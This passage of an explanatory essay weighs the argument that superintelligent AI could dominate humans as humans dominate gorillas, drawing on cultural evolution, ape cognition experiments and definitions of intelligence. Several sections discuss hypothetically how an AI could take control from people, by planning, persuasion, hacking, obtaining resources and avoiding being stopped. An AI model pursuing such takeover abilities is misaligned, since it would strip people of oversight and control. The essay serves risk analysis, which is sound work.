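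The steady rise fits Christiano's expectation that developers who aim to make AI useful will improve its usefulness continuously. But an index can also look smooth because it averages tests on which the jumps come at different times. Yudkowsky's example of an abrupt jump is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He argues that it contained little new compared with earlier AI, but it still broke the previous trend in how well computers played.

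Neither pattern shows directly whether the returns to intelligence are steep. The index measures performance on tests, and the distance between two scores does not correspond to any natural measure of power. Developers have also used rapidly increasing amounts of computing to achieve the steady rise, which may be a sign of diminishing returns on computing, whereas Yudkowsky argues that human evolution did not need exponentially larger brains. On the other hand, each additional point on the index might add more to what a system can do than the one before.

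Taking control from people would probably resemble the ten-step puzzle more than an average of many tests. A system would have to plan, persuade, obtain resources and avoid being stopped, and failure at any of these might ruin the attempt. So it could improve steadily for years without coming close to succeeding, then become dangerous after a fairly small further improvement. People could delay that point by making each step harder as they saw AI improve.

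## Did individual intelligence or accumulated culture give humans their power?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. If that history were a single day, farming would start at 11:02 p.m., writing at 11:36 p.m., and the Industrial Revolution just over a minute before midnight.

Human brains were already about their present size near the start of that day. The usual explanation for what happened in its last hour is cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits and improves until they exceed what one person could invent.

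The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for the cultural explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises him as arguing that people owe their position less to raw problem-solving than to learning from demonstration and living in large groups, which let techniques improve over many lifetimes. For example, most people can learn to use Arabic numerals, but few could have invented them.

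Henrich cites European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had learned from the Yandruwandha that nardoo, a kind of fern, was edible, but they apparently didn't prepare it properly, and it seems to have weakened them further. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

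Isolated groups can also lose technology without becoming less intelligent. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or make bows. They went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

These cases show that human intelligence achieves much less without the right cultural inheritance, but not that intelligence was unimportant, because a chimpanzee living with the Yandruwandha would not have learned to make nardoo cakes.

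David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses the cultural account to criticize writing on AI risk. In a passage from his book *Better without AI*, quoted by another commenter, he complains that this literature assumes superintelligence will bring "superpowers" but rarely examines which ones or how they would work. He answers the comparison with chimpanzees by saying that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He says the technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution.

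Chapman's case is strong for the Industrial Revolution. It began about ten generations ago, too recently for evolution to have made people much cleverer, and human power has increased enormously since. His claim about the earlier period goes too far. If humans caused most of the extinctions of mammoths, ground sloths and other giant animals, they were far more powerful than chimpanzees tens of thousands of years before anybody farmed. But those hunters had spears, fire and warm clothing, which are also products of culture, so the extinctions are evidence against Chapman's dates more than against his cultural explanation.

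Climate may explain part of the delay. People began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that they had been capable of it for some time but conditions had been unfavorable.

### Testing toddlers against apes

If the cultural account is right, young children who have not yet absorbed much culture should be no better than apes at practical problems, but already better at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were about two and a half, too young to read or go to school.

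Every participant completed a long series of tasks. Some concerned the physical world, such as judging quantities or finding a hidden object, and others concerned social skills, such as following a gesture or copying a solution. In one task, a reward was inside a tube. The apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while the children copied how the experimenter had opened it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

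Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children clearly outperformed both ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence. They proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved particular social skills for taking part in a cultural group and exchanging knowledge within it.

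Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that this experiment and eight others like it did not give apes and children the same test. Only the apes were in cages. Unlike most of the apes, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. Researchers recruited the children mainly through advertisements but took whichever apes a zoo or sanctuary had, and they used different procedures for the two groups. The groups also differed in age; in Herrmann's study, the children were all two and the apes were between three and 21.

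Some of these differences evidently matter. In an older experiment, children did better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among humans and did about as well as the children. In another experiment, researchers reported that one-year-olds would point at a toy from a distance, while apes always moved as close as they could to food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When Leavens and other researchers placed food roughly as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, about half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were, as had about half of the children.

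Leavens and colleagues compare these experiments to the early intelligence tests of US army recruits, in which recent immigrants scored badly and psychologists blamed their ancestry instead of their unfamiliarity with English. The comparison is harsh, but the criticism of the method seems right. It shows that the experiments can't separate the effects of the children's evolutionary inheritance from those of their upbringing, though it doesn't show that apes equal children at social learning.

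Researchers have since dealt with some of the objections. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that children still copied actions when tested "behind bars", and that apes still didn't when other apes gave the demonstrations. Chimpanzees in sanctuaries did no better than those in a zoo. These controls address cages and demonstrators better than they address upbringing, since few apes have ever grown up as children do. Kalan studies wild apes and Tennie mostly captive ones, and they wrote the paper to calm a long quarrel between the two camps. They consider it settled that apes have culture, but still an open question whether apes spontaneously copy know-how.

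The physical tasks may be too coarse to detect a difference in general intelligence between a chimpanzee and a child. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim about ravens, as its title indicates. A two-year-old's brain also has years of development ahead. Adults would do far better on the physical tasks, but they have had decades of culture, and nobody could ethically raise a person without it to find out how much of the improvement it caused.

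### Can animals learn what they could not invent?

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, looked directly for cumulative culture in groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. They gave each group a puzzle box with three levels, each building on the one before and offering a better reward. Solving it involved opening doors, pushing buttons and turning a dial.

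After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third level, and no capuchin had after 53 hours, according to the student newspaper Felix (2012). The children had only two and a half hours. Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, said that five of the eight groups of children showed evidence of cumulative culture, whereas the successful chimpanzee's solution didn't seem to spread to any others (CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers*). Children who had solved a level often taught those who were struggling and gave away some of the stickers they had won (Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles*). The children also copied one another a lot.

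Dean and colleagues linked the children's success to this combination of teaching, copying and generosity, but they hadn't tested whether a child could solve the whole box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* tested this and found that children can reach the last level without social support. The original experiment still showed that a good solution spread much more readily among children than among chimpanzees. But it didn't show cumulative culture in the stricter sense, in which children build something that no single child could have invented.

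Apes may also be slow to replace a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a food token out of a box, then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. Most switched once the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, so they were capable of it. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 167 children aged three to five, most of whom adopted the better method after seeing it.

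Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge the idea that only humans can learn skills from others that they couldn't work out alone. Many researchers held this view until recently. On this view, each ape could invent for itself traditions such as cracking nuts, perhaps after noticing where others find food or which objects they use.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a kind of vending machine that released peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole, and push the drawer back. The machines stood in the enclosures for three months with about 75 balls lying around each, and nobody solved one, although both groups once managed to break off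 the lid and eat the stock.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, which took eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the trick, each after watching at least nine successes. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that each success a chimpanzee watched increased its rate of learning by at least 46.1% of the rate for learning alone, so a chimpanzee that had watched ten would learn at least about 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none. Most of the chimpanzees never learned the trick, including one called Renate, who watched 406 successes.

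*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with insects. To reach sugar solution in a box, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days without opening any. Even the demonstrators learned only because the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. But five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without receiving a reward for the first step.

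All five successful bees had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees paired with demonstrators that made two separate pushes all failed. The successful bees may therefore have followed so closely that they squeezed through too, and then connected the movement with the sugar. A bee can learn a skill effectively this way without understanding what the demonstrator is doing.

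Together the two experiments are good evidence against the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to invent alone. They are not decisive, because an animal might have succeeded alone in a longer trial, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open exactly what their chimpanzees copied. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports a contrary result from the same sanctuary, where six kinds of social help all failed, though the study tested only four animals.

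Neither 2024 experiment shows cumulative culture in animals, however. Humans designed the boxes and taught the first solution, and no chimpanzee or bee then improved on it. Homing pigeons did find progressively better routes when experimenters kept replacing one member of a pair with a newcomer, but a single pigeon could in principle have found the same route. In the wild, some chimpanzee techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey look as though successive generations added to them. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* treats this as a reasonable inference but notes that nobody has directly documented the history. Animals therefore seem to have several ingredients of cumulative culture, and humans differ in how far they take the process.

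Somewhat better teachers and copyists could end up with a vastly richer culture, which is how a difference of degree could become so large. Suppose each generation adds *a* new techniques and passes on a fraction *r* of those it already has. The stock stops growing at *a*/(1 − *r*) techniques, when additions only replace losses. If each generation adds one technique and keeps half of the rest, the stock levels off at two. If it keeps 90%, the stock reaches ten, and if it keeps 99%, it reaches 100. Real cultures are much less regular than this. The same reasoning may also explain why the Polar Inuit lost the kayak, since a small group can lose a technique when a few people die.

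### Culture also depends on intelligence

Those who credit individual intelligence can reasonably reply that human culture must depend on something in human minds, since access to libraries wouldn't make chimpanzees powerful. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special abilities for learning from one another, also implies this. And someone has to come up with each improvement before others can copy it.

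Individual intelligence and accumulated culture may also reinforce each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that species whose members have many chances to learn from others evolve a better general ability to learn, though a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes.

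Henrich describes a similar feedback in humans. Once people knew how to cook and grind food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and feed bigger brains, which made them better at acquiring culture. *Limits to Learning* adds that tools replaced muscle, allowing humans to become physically weaker. If so, the contributions of brains and culture to human power are hard to separate. Even this compromise is disputed, however. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that culture accumulates through repeated social transmission alone, without special mental abilities. That would make it harder to explain why only humans have accumulated so much of it.

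The cultural account therefore changes the second line of AI Impacts' argument, that humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities. It would be more accurate to say that humans dominate because they accumulate knowledge and act on it together, which their cognitive abilities make possible. The first line, that humans do dominate, is unaffected, because gorillas depend on human decisions just as much whether rifles came from a thousand years of metalworking or from one genius.

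If human power comes from accumulated knowledge, a superintelligence's relevant rival is humanity as a whole, with its laboratories, factories and institutions, rather than the best individual human. A machine could be cleverer than any living person and still be far less powerful than humanity collectively.

### What an AI would inherit

On the cultural account, a brilliant machine cut off from the rest of the world would be much like Burke and Wills. It might reason better than anybody, but it would have to rediscover chemistry before it could make a drug, and it would have no suppliers. The commenter who summarised Henrich similarly argues that a language model's code and computers might not have achieved much if taken back to 1950, because there was no internet for the model to learn from.

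AI developers train their systems on a large share of what people have written, so a new model starts with more of the human record than anyone could read in a lifetime. This makes the cultural account much less reassuring than it might seem, because a machine can use that record without repeating the thousands of years people took to build it.

An AI inherits mainly the knowledge that people have recorded. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the people who knew how to make and use it died, and much modern skill still passes from person to person. A surgeon or a welder, for example, learns partly by working beside somebody experienced. An AI can't learn such skills just by reading, but it might acquire them from video, from robots or by trial and error.

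People also disagree about whether AI is an heir to human culture or one of the tools humans use to pass it on. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups these models with inventions such as print and markets, which organise and pass on what people know. It argues that such technologies work only because individual humans perceive a changing world, act on it, and form new beliefs and goals. On this view, a language model is more like a library than a second species, and its power belongs to the people who use it.

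That description becomes less convincing as AI adds to the record as well as passing it on. The solutions to open mathematical problems that Noah Smith cites are such additions. Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof needs no experiment, whereas adding to medicine or engineering usually means testing ideas in the physical world. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) goes much further and predicts that AI will use human language and symbols to build a culture of its own, ending an "intellectual monopoly" thousands of years old. Nobody yet knows whether that will happen, but the cultural account gives a reason to watch for it, because it implies that a system that extends human knowledge is a much more plausible rival than one that only stores it.

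AI also has an advantage in passing knowledge on. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and most of that expertise is lost when the expert dies, whereas copies of an AI could quickly share what each one learns, as MIRI noted. Suppose 10,000 copies each spend a day on a different problem and share what they find. By the next morning, each could draw on 10,000 days of work, or about 27 years. This is an upper limit, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots and may all make the same mistake, and because growing a cell culture or testing a bridge takes as long for an AI as for a person. Even at a fraction of that rate, AI would gain expertise much faster than any human institution can train people.

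A different commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that this could give AI the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, arguing that humans already accumulate culture and AI could only do it faster. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, likewise argues that nothing can repeat the leap that culture gave humans. The calculation about retention offers some support, because people with writing and computers already keep most of what they choose to record. A machine could therefore gain little by forgetting less and would have to add more each year.

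But speed alone could leave people dependent. Another participant in the discussion imagines waking up for only one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes within a few of those days. Someone living this way would still have a human brain and full access to human culture, but little influence over what happened next.

Unlike gorillas, which can't learn metalworking from the humans who control their forests, people could read about an AI's discoveries and use them, unless the AI or its owners kept them secret. Each discovery would then make people more capable too, but this would help them stay in control only while they could understand, check and apply the discoveries about as quickly as the machines could.

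## Is intelligence a single scale on which humans outrank apes?

In AI Impacts' version of the argument, humans dominate other animals because their cognitive abilities are superior, and AI will overtake them. Both claims seem to rank animals, people and machines on a single scale, from least to most intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of that order in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that in everyday life people imagine a line running from the village idiot to Einstein. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and then continues far to the right, leaving plenty of room for machines. He puts these two close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". The cognitive scientist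 Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right, because the distances depend on what one measures. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the picture and claims that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by any objective measure, including neuron counts and performance on tasks. This is plausible for neuron counts but not for every task. On an exam in general relativity, a mouse and an average adult would both score about zero, and Einstein would score far higher.

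Ranking minds by intelligence is a separate claim from saying how far apart they are. The comparison with gorillas depends mainly on the ranking, with machines above humans and humans above apes. Forecasts of how quickly AI would pass from ordinary human ability to genius also depend on the distances.

### The case against a single line

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, and even writes differential equations for it, although nobody has a useful measure or even a definition of intelligence across animals. Davis accepts that Einstein and the village idiot are very close in intelligence compared with a human and a mouse, but he denies that AI must therefore take much longer to get from mouse to human than from average human to Einstein. One reason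 he gives is that scientists know less about the rare processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those everybody shares.

Computer chess supports him. Programs were beating some amateurs in tournaments by the late 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. They took about three decades to cross a range that Yudkowsky's line shows as a tiny gap.

Davis also doubts that making a machine faster makes it more intelligent. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can, provided its owner waits ten times as long. This is a fair point about what the machines can do eventually, but it matters less if they are rivals. B could finish planning that would take A a year in about five weeks, and A would not get the extra time.

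Kevin Kelly (2017) argues against ranking species on a single scale of intelligence. He compares this ranking to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish below mammals and mammals below humans. Every species alive today has the same history of about three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. Each has many kinds of cognition, and he says a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

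The comparison with evolution doesn't help him much. A cheetah and a sloth are equally evolved, but the cheetah is faster. His point about many kinds of cognition is stronger, but whether humans rank higher overall depends on how much each kind counts. Suppose a human scores 9 for planning and 5 for remembering locations, while a squirrel scores 1 and 8. If planning makes up a fraction *w* of the total and remembering locations makes up the rest, the human gets 5 + 4*w* and the squirrel gets 8 − 7*w*. The human scores higher when *w* is more than 3/11, or about 27%.

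Kelly is right that there is no single correct ranking, because there is no neutral way to choose the weights *w*. But he goes too far in calling "smarter than humans" meaningless. The phrase has a meaning if it comes with a list of abilities. A creature that is better than humans at every ability on the list ranks above them whatever the weights, and one that is better at nearly all of them ranks above them under most weights.

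The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, raises the more practical objection that a test may measure something other than intelligence. Capuchin monkeys in his laboratory kept doing badly at recognising faces on one particular day of the week. A fidgety student volunteer was making them nervous, and their scores improved dramatically once she left the project. De Waal thinks that even cats and dogs are too different for researchers to design a test that both would approach in the same way. He also accuses scientists of changing definitions to keep humans on top, for example by inventing a category of "true imitation" that apes supposedly lacked. Better experiments could partly answer his objection, because it concerns the evidence for a ranking, but no experiment could settle Kelly's question of how much acorns should count.

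### Ayumu's memory

The evidence for Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people comes mostly from one chimpanzee.

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reports that six chimpanzees at Kyoto University learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In one test, five numerals appeared briefly in random positions before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average. The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, left too little time to look around the screen.

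A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu was about equally accurate at every exposure time. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, and none of the nine university students who took the same test scored nearly as high. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average, and both her accuracy and the students' fell as the exposure time got shorter.

The comparison was seriously flawed because Ayumu had practised and the students hadn't. Each chimpanzee also completed ten test sessions of 50 trials, while each student completed one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students to outperform Ayumu, as the blogger Jason Collins recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a correction to his earlier post "Chimps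 1, Humans 0".

Ayumu may still be unmatched on a different task, in which all nine numerals stay visible until the player touches the first, and squares then cover the other eight. At five and a half, he got more than 80% of these trials right and took about two-thirds of a second to make his first touch. As of 2014, nobody had shown that a human could match his speed and accuracy. Matsuzawa was dismayed that researchers trained to catch up, and said he didn't understand why humans had to be superior in everything. But researchers needed that training to tell whether Ayumu did better because he was a chimpanzee or because he had practiced more.

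Humans do better on other tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold two items, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. They put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. In a 2019 experiment, however, chimpanzees performed like seven-year-olds on a task that needed little training, according to SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*.

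Russell's example is therefore probably wrong, but this helps his conclusion. He wanted to show that a chimpanzee could outperform humans in one ability and still be less intelligent overall. If chimpanzees don't outperform humans even in that ability, it is easier to rank humans above them.

### Chimpanzees at games and at weighing evidence

A guessing game is a better candidate for a chimpanzee advantage. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play against each other on touch panels. Each pressed Left or Right. The "Matcher" won food if both pressed the same side, and the "Mismatcher" won if they pressed different sides. Predictable players lose, so both should vary their choices. Game theory predicts how often each should choose Right at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can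 gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose a match on Left earns the Matcher three pieces of apple and a match on Right earns one. If the Mismatcher chose each side half the time, the Matcher would do best by always choosing Left. The Mismatcher should therefore choose Right 75% of the time. Left then earns the Matcher an average of 0.75 pieces (3 × 25%), and so does Right (1 × 75%). Oddly, a change in the Matcher's rewards should change only the Mismatcher's behaviour.

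The chimpanzees played almost exactly as theory predicted. Across three versions of the game, Mismatchers should have chosen Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and they chose it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played the third version. Their choices differed from the prediction by an average of about 13 percentage points, compared with two for the chimpanzees. This gap between the species remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials, as many as the people had played.

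Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were not identical for the two species. The chimpanzees played against their own mothers or offspring, and had used touch panels in earlier experiments. The people could not talk to each other, so the experiment excluded the ability that probably contributes most to human power. The results suggest that chimpanzees may be at least as good as people at outguessing a rival, but that skill is not how people control the chimpanzees' forests.

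Chimpanzees also do well at changing their minds for good reasons, an ability philosophers long considered uniquely human. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee chose between two containers after getting a clue about which one held food, such as a rattle when the experimenter shook it or a view through a window. It then got a clue that favoured the other container and could choose again. The chimpanzees mostly kept to their choice when the new evidence was weaker and switched when it was stronger. In one of the five experiments, the researchers revealed that what had looked like fruit was only a picture. Flam (2025), in *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, reports that the chimpanzees then discounted it and went back to weaker clues they remembered.

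Flam's headline goes beyond the study, which tested chimpanzees, not AI. A more useful part of her column is a comparison by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who likens intelligence to nobility, an idea that mixed social rank with good character. Flam suggests that humans, as hierarchical primates, instinctively connect higher rank with dominance, and so assume that an AI that outranks people will rule them. This instinct may explain why Yudkowsky's line is so persuasive, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

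Children and chimpanzees do respond differently when the evidence comes from someone else. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment with two boxes whose windows made the rewards inside look larger or smaller. When a second view contradicted their first choice, apes and five-year-old children looked again before deciding, but three-year-olds didn't. When a partner pointed to the other box, children of both ages tended to check, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. This fits the results on social learning, and a single score for reasoning would hide the difference.

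### Does one ability lie behind the others?

The strongest evidence for a single scale is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical summary of this pattern the general factor, or *g*. If animals show the same pattern, intelligence may be more than an arbitrary bundle of skills.

Animals' mental abilities go together, at least to some extent. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of many laboratory tests to compare groups of non-human primates. Groups that did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on others, and the great apes did best overall. Total brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence on differences between individuals of the same species and found signs of a general factor in rodents and some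 primates, though not in every study.

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) argues instead that there is not "one cognition". Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, because a general factor is a tendency with many exceptions. Similarly, people who are good at one sport are often good at others, but nobody can say whether the best swimmer is a better athlete than the best sprinter. The results also depend on which tests researchers choose, and human researchers presumably include more tests of abilities that matter to humans.

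A high score on such tests doesn't necessarily bring success outside the laboratory either. Total brain size predicted primates' test results, but it had no detectable effect on whether mammals survived when people released them in new countries. The general factor is therefore good evidence that apes are cleverer than monkeys and reasonable evidence that humans are cleverer than apes, but much weaker evidence that a higher score automatically brings more power.

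A general intelligence factor found among animals doesn't have to apply to machines. Abilities may be correlated in primates because all primates have similar brains, and an AI doesn't have a primate brain.

### Two definitions and the rankings they give

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which Ngo reworded, does produce a single scale. They turned "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

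Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a board game. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.

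Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of two and five bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets a total of 0.2. An agent that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one gets only about 0.16, although it has mastered the complex environment.

The formula gives every agent a number, so it can rank a squirrel, a gorilla and a machine. But nobody can calculate that number, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure the program's length. The formula does set how much acorns should count, which was Kelly's question, but it does so by a convention he need not accept.

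François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this view, great skill at a task may show little intelligence if it took an enormous amount of training.

The two definitions can give different results, as the board game Go illustrates. According to Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million matches against versions of itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could not have played more than 50,000 games. AlphaGo was the better player, but it needed at least 2,000 times as much practice, so Lee was probably more intelligent by Chollet's standard.

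Buckner, a philosopher, warns that such comparisons may undercount human experience. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles and may replay the memory during sleep, so Buckner suggests counting the session as tens of thousands of examples instead of one. He thinks critics often measure both AI and apes against an inflated picture of human thought. If he is right, counting matches overstates Lee's lead in efficiency, though nobody knows by how much.

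Chollet's definition leaves out the skills a machine already has, which matter for the gorilla comparison. A machine that learned slowly could still use what it had learned against people, and copies of it could have the same skills without repeating the practice. Efficient learning would matter most when the machine faced something new, such as people trying to stop it in ways it had never met. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, one of Chollet's tests, jumped in 2026, which suggests that people can't rely on keeping an advantage in such situations.

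### AI's uneven profile

However intelligence is defined, AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that even within one domain it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make. The paper defines general intelligence in much the same words as Legg and Hutter, but argues that any way of reducing it to a single number would be arbitrary.

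In one of Buckner's examples of these odd mistakes, from about 2014, an image-recognition program identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then altered the image too slightly for a person to see, and the program identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. More recent systems show the same mixture of ability and error on a larger scale. They have solved open mathematical problems, as Noah Smith noted, but they have also confidently given wrong answers when a sensible person would have admitted to not knowing.

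An uneven profile of abilities makes it hard to name a date on which AI overtakes humans, and there might be no such date. AI could pass humans in mathematics years before it passes them in running a small business. This is a problem for the fourth line of AI Impacts' argument as stated.

Kelly thinks that the profile will always be uneven, because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift a person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This argument is reasonable for bodies but less so for software, which can call on a separate program for chess or arithmetic when it needs one. Trade-offs also didn't stop humans from becoming better than chimpanzees at most things. But if Kelly were right, nobody could build a superintelligence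 as this debate defines it, a system that is better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Which abilities matter for control?

Defenders of the gorilla comparison can concede nearly all of this and make the narrower claim that an AI would need to be better than people only at whatever brings control. It could remain worse at everything else, just as humans don't need to remember acorns better than squirrels do to decide whether a wood is cut down.

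This reply seems right, and it also addresses a puzzle that Davis raises. He notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than during the evolution of humans, but the earlier growth brought no comparable power. He therefore asks whether a superintelligence might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. If control depends on particular abilities, elephants lack power because they lack those abilities, and general cleverness would be a poor guide to whether an AI has them.

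But the reply needs a list of the relevant abilities, and writers on AI have proposed several. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, and earning money. His list partly answers David Chapman's complaint that the literature rarely says which superpowers it means. In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith similarly emphasises science, strategy, planning and an understanding of what power would make possible. Musk, in his remarks about dolphins, adds the ability to manipulate objects.

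Kelly would object that science requires experiments as well as thinking. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would discover nothing new about particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells take days or years however clever the experimenter is. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could cure every disease in a week. It is a weaker reason to think humans would keep control, because people emptied forests of gorillas with rifles and chainsaws, without solving the hardest problems in science. An AI would need an advantage over its opponents, which existing technology might provide.

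Davis raises another doubt about Bostrom's list. He argues that a master manipulator would need to understand what people consider moral, and he sees no great technical difficulty in getting an AI with that understanding to behave morally. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is not, because a con artist may know exactly what his victims consider decent and still cheat them.

It also matters whether an AI would need every ability on the list. Suppose a plan has six steps that must all succeed, and a system succeeds 99% of the time at five of them but only 20% of the time at the sixth. The plan then has about a 19% chance of working. If developers improve only the weak ability, raising it to 90%, the chance rises to about 86%. A serious weakness could therefore protect people for a while, as long as the system can't get around it by hiring somebody or using another program.

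The narrower claim would become circular if its defenders decided which abilities were relevant only after seeing who won. They can avoid this by naming the abilities beforehand and measuring each one separately. Researchers can already test how well AI systems persuade people, break into computers or carry out long projects. A government that waited for AI to overtake humans on an overall scale might act too late, because a system could surpass people in all three abilities while remaining worse than them at many other things.

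## Would the gap between superintelligent AI and humans exceed the gap between humans and apes?

An AI could surpass people at persuasion, hacking and long projects, but only slightly. A slight lead probably wouldn't put people in the gorillas' position, so the analogy requires a wide gap. Some writers expect a gap even wider than the one between humans and apes, partly because they infer from human evolution that modest improvements in a mind bring huge gains. Nobody has a neutral way to rank minds on one scale, so the answer depends on which advantage one measures.

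### Speed, numbers and quality

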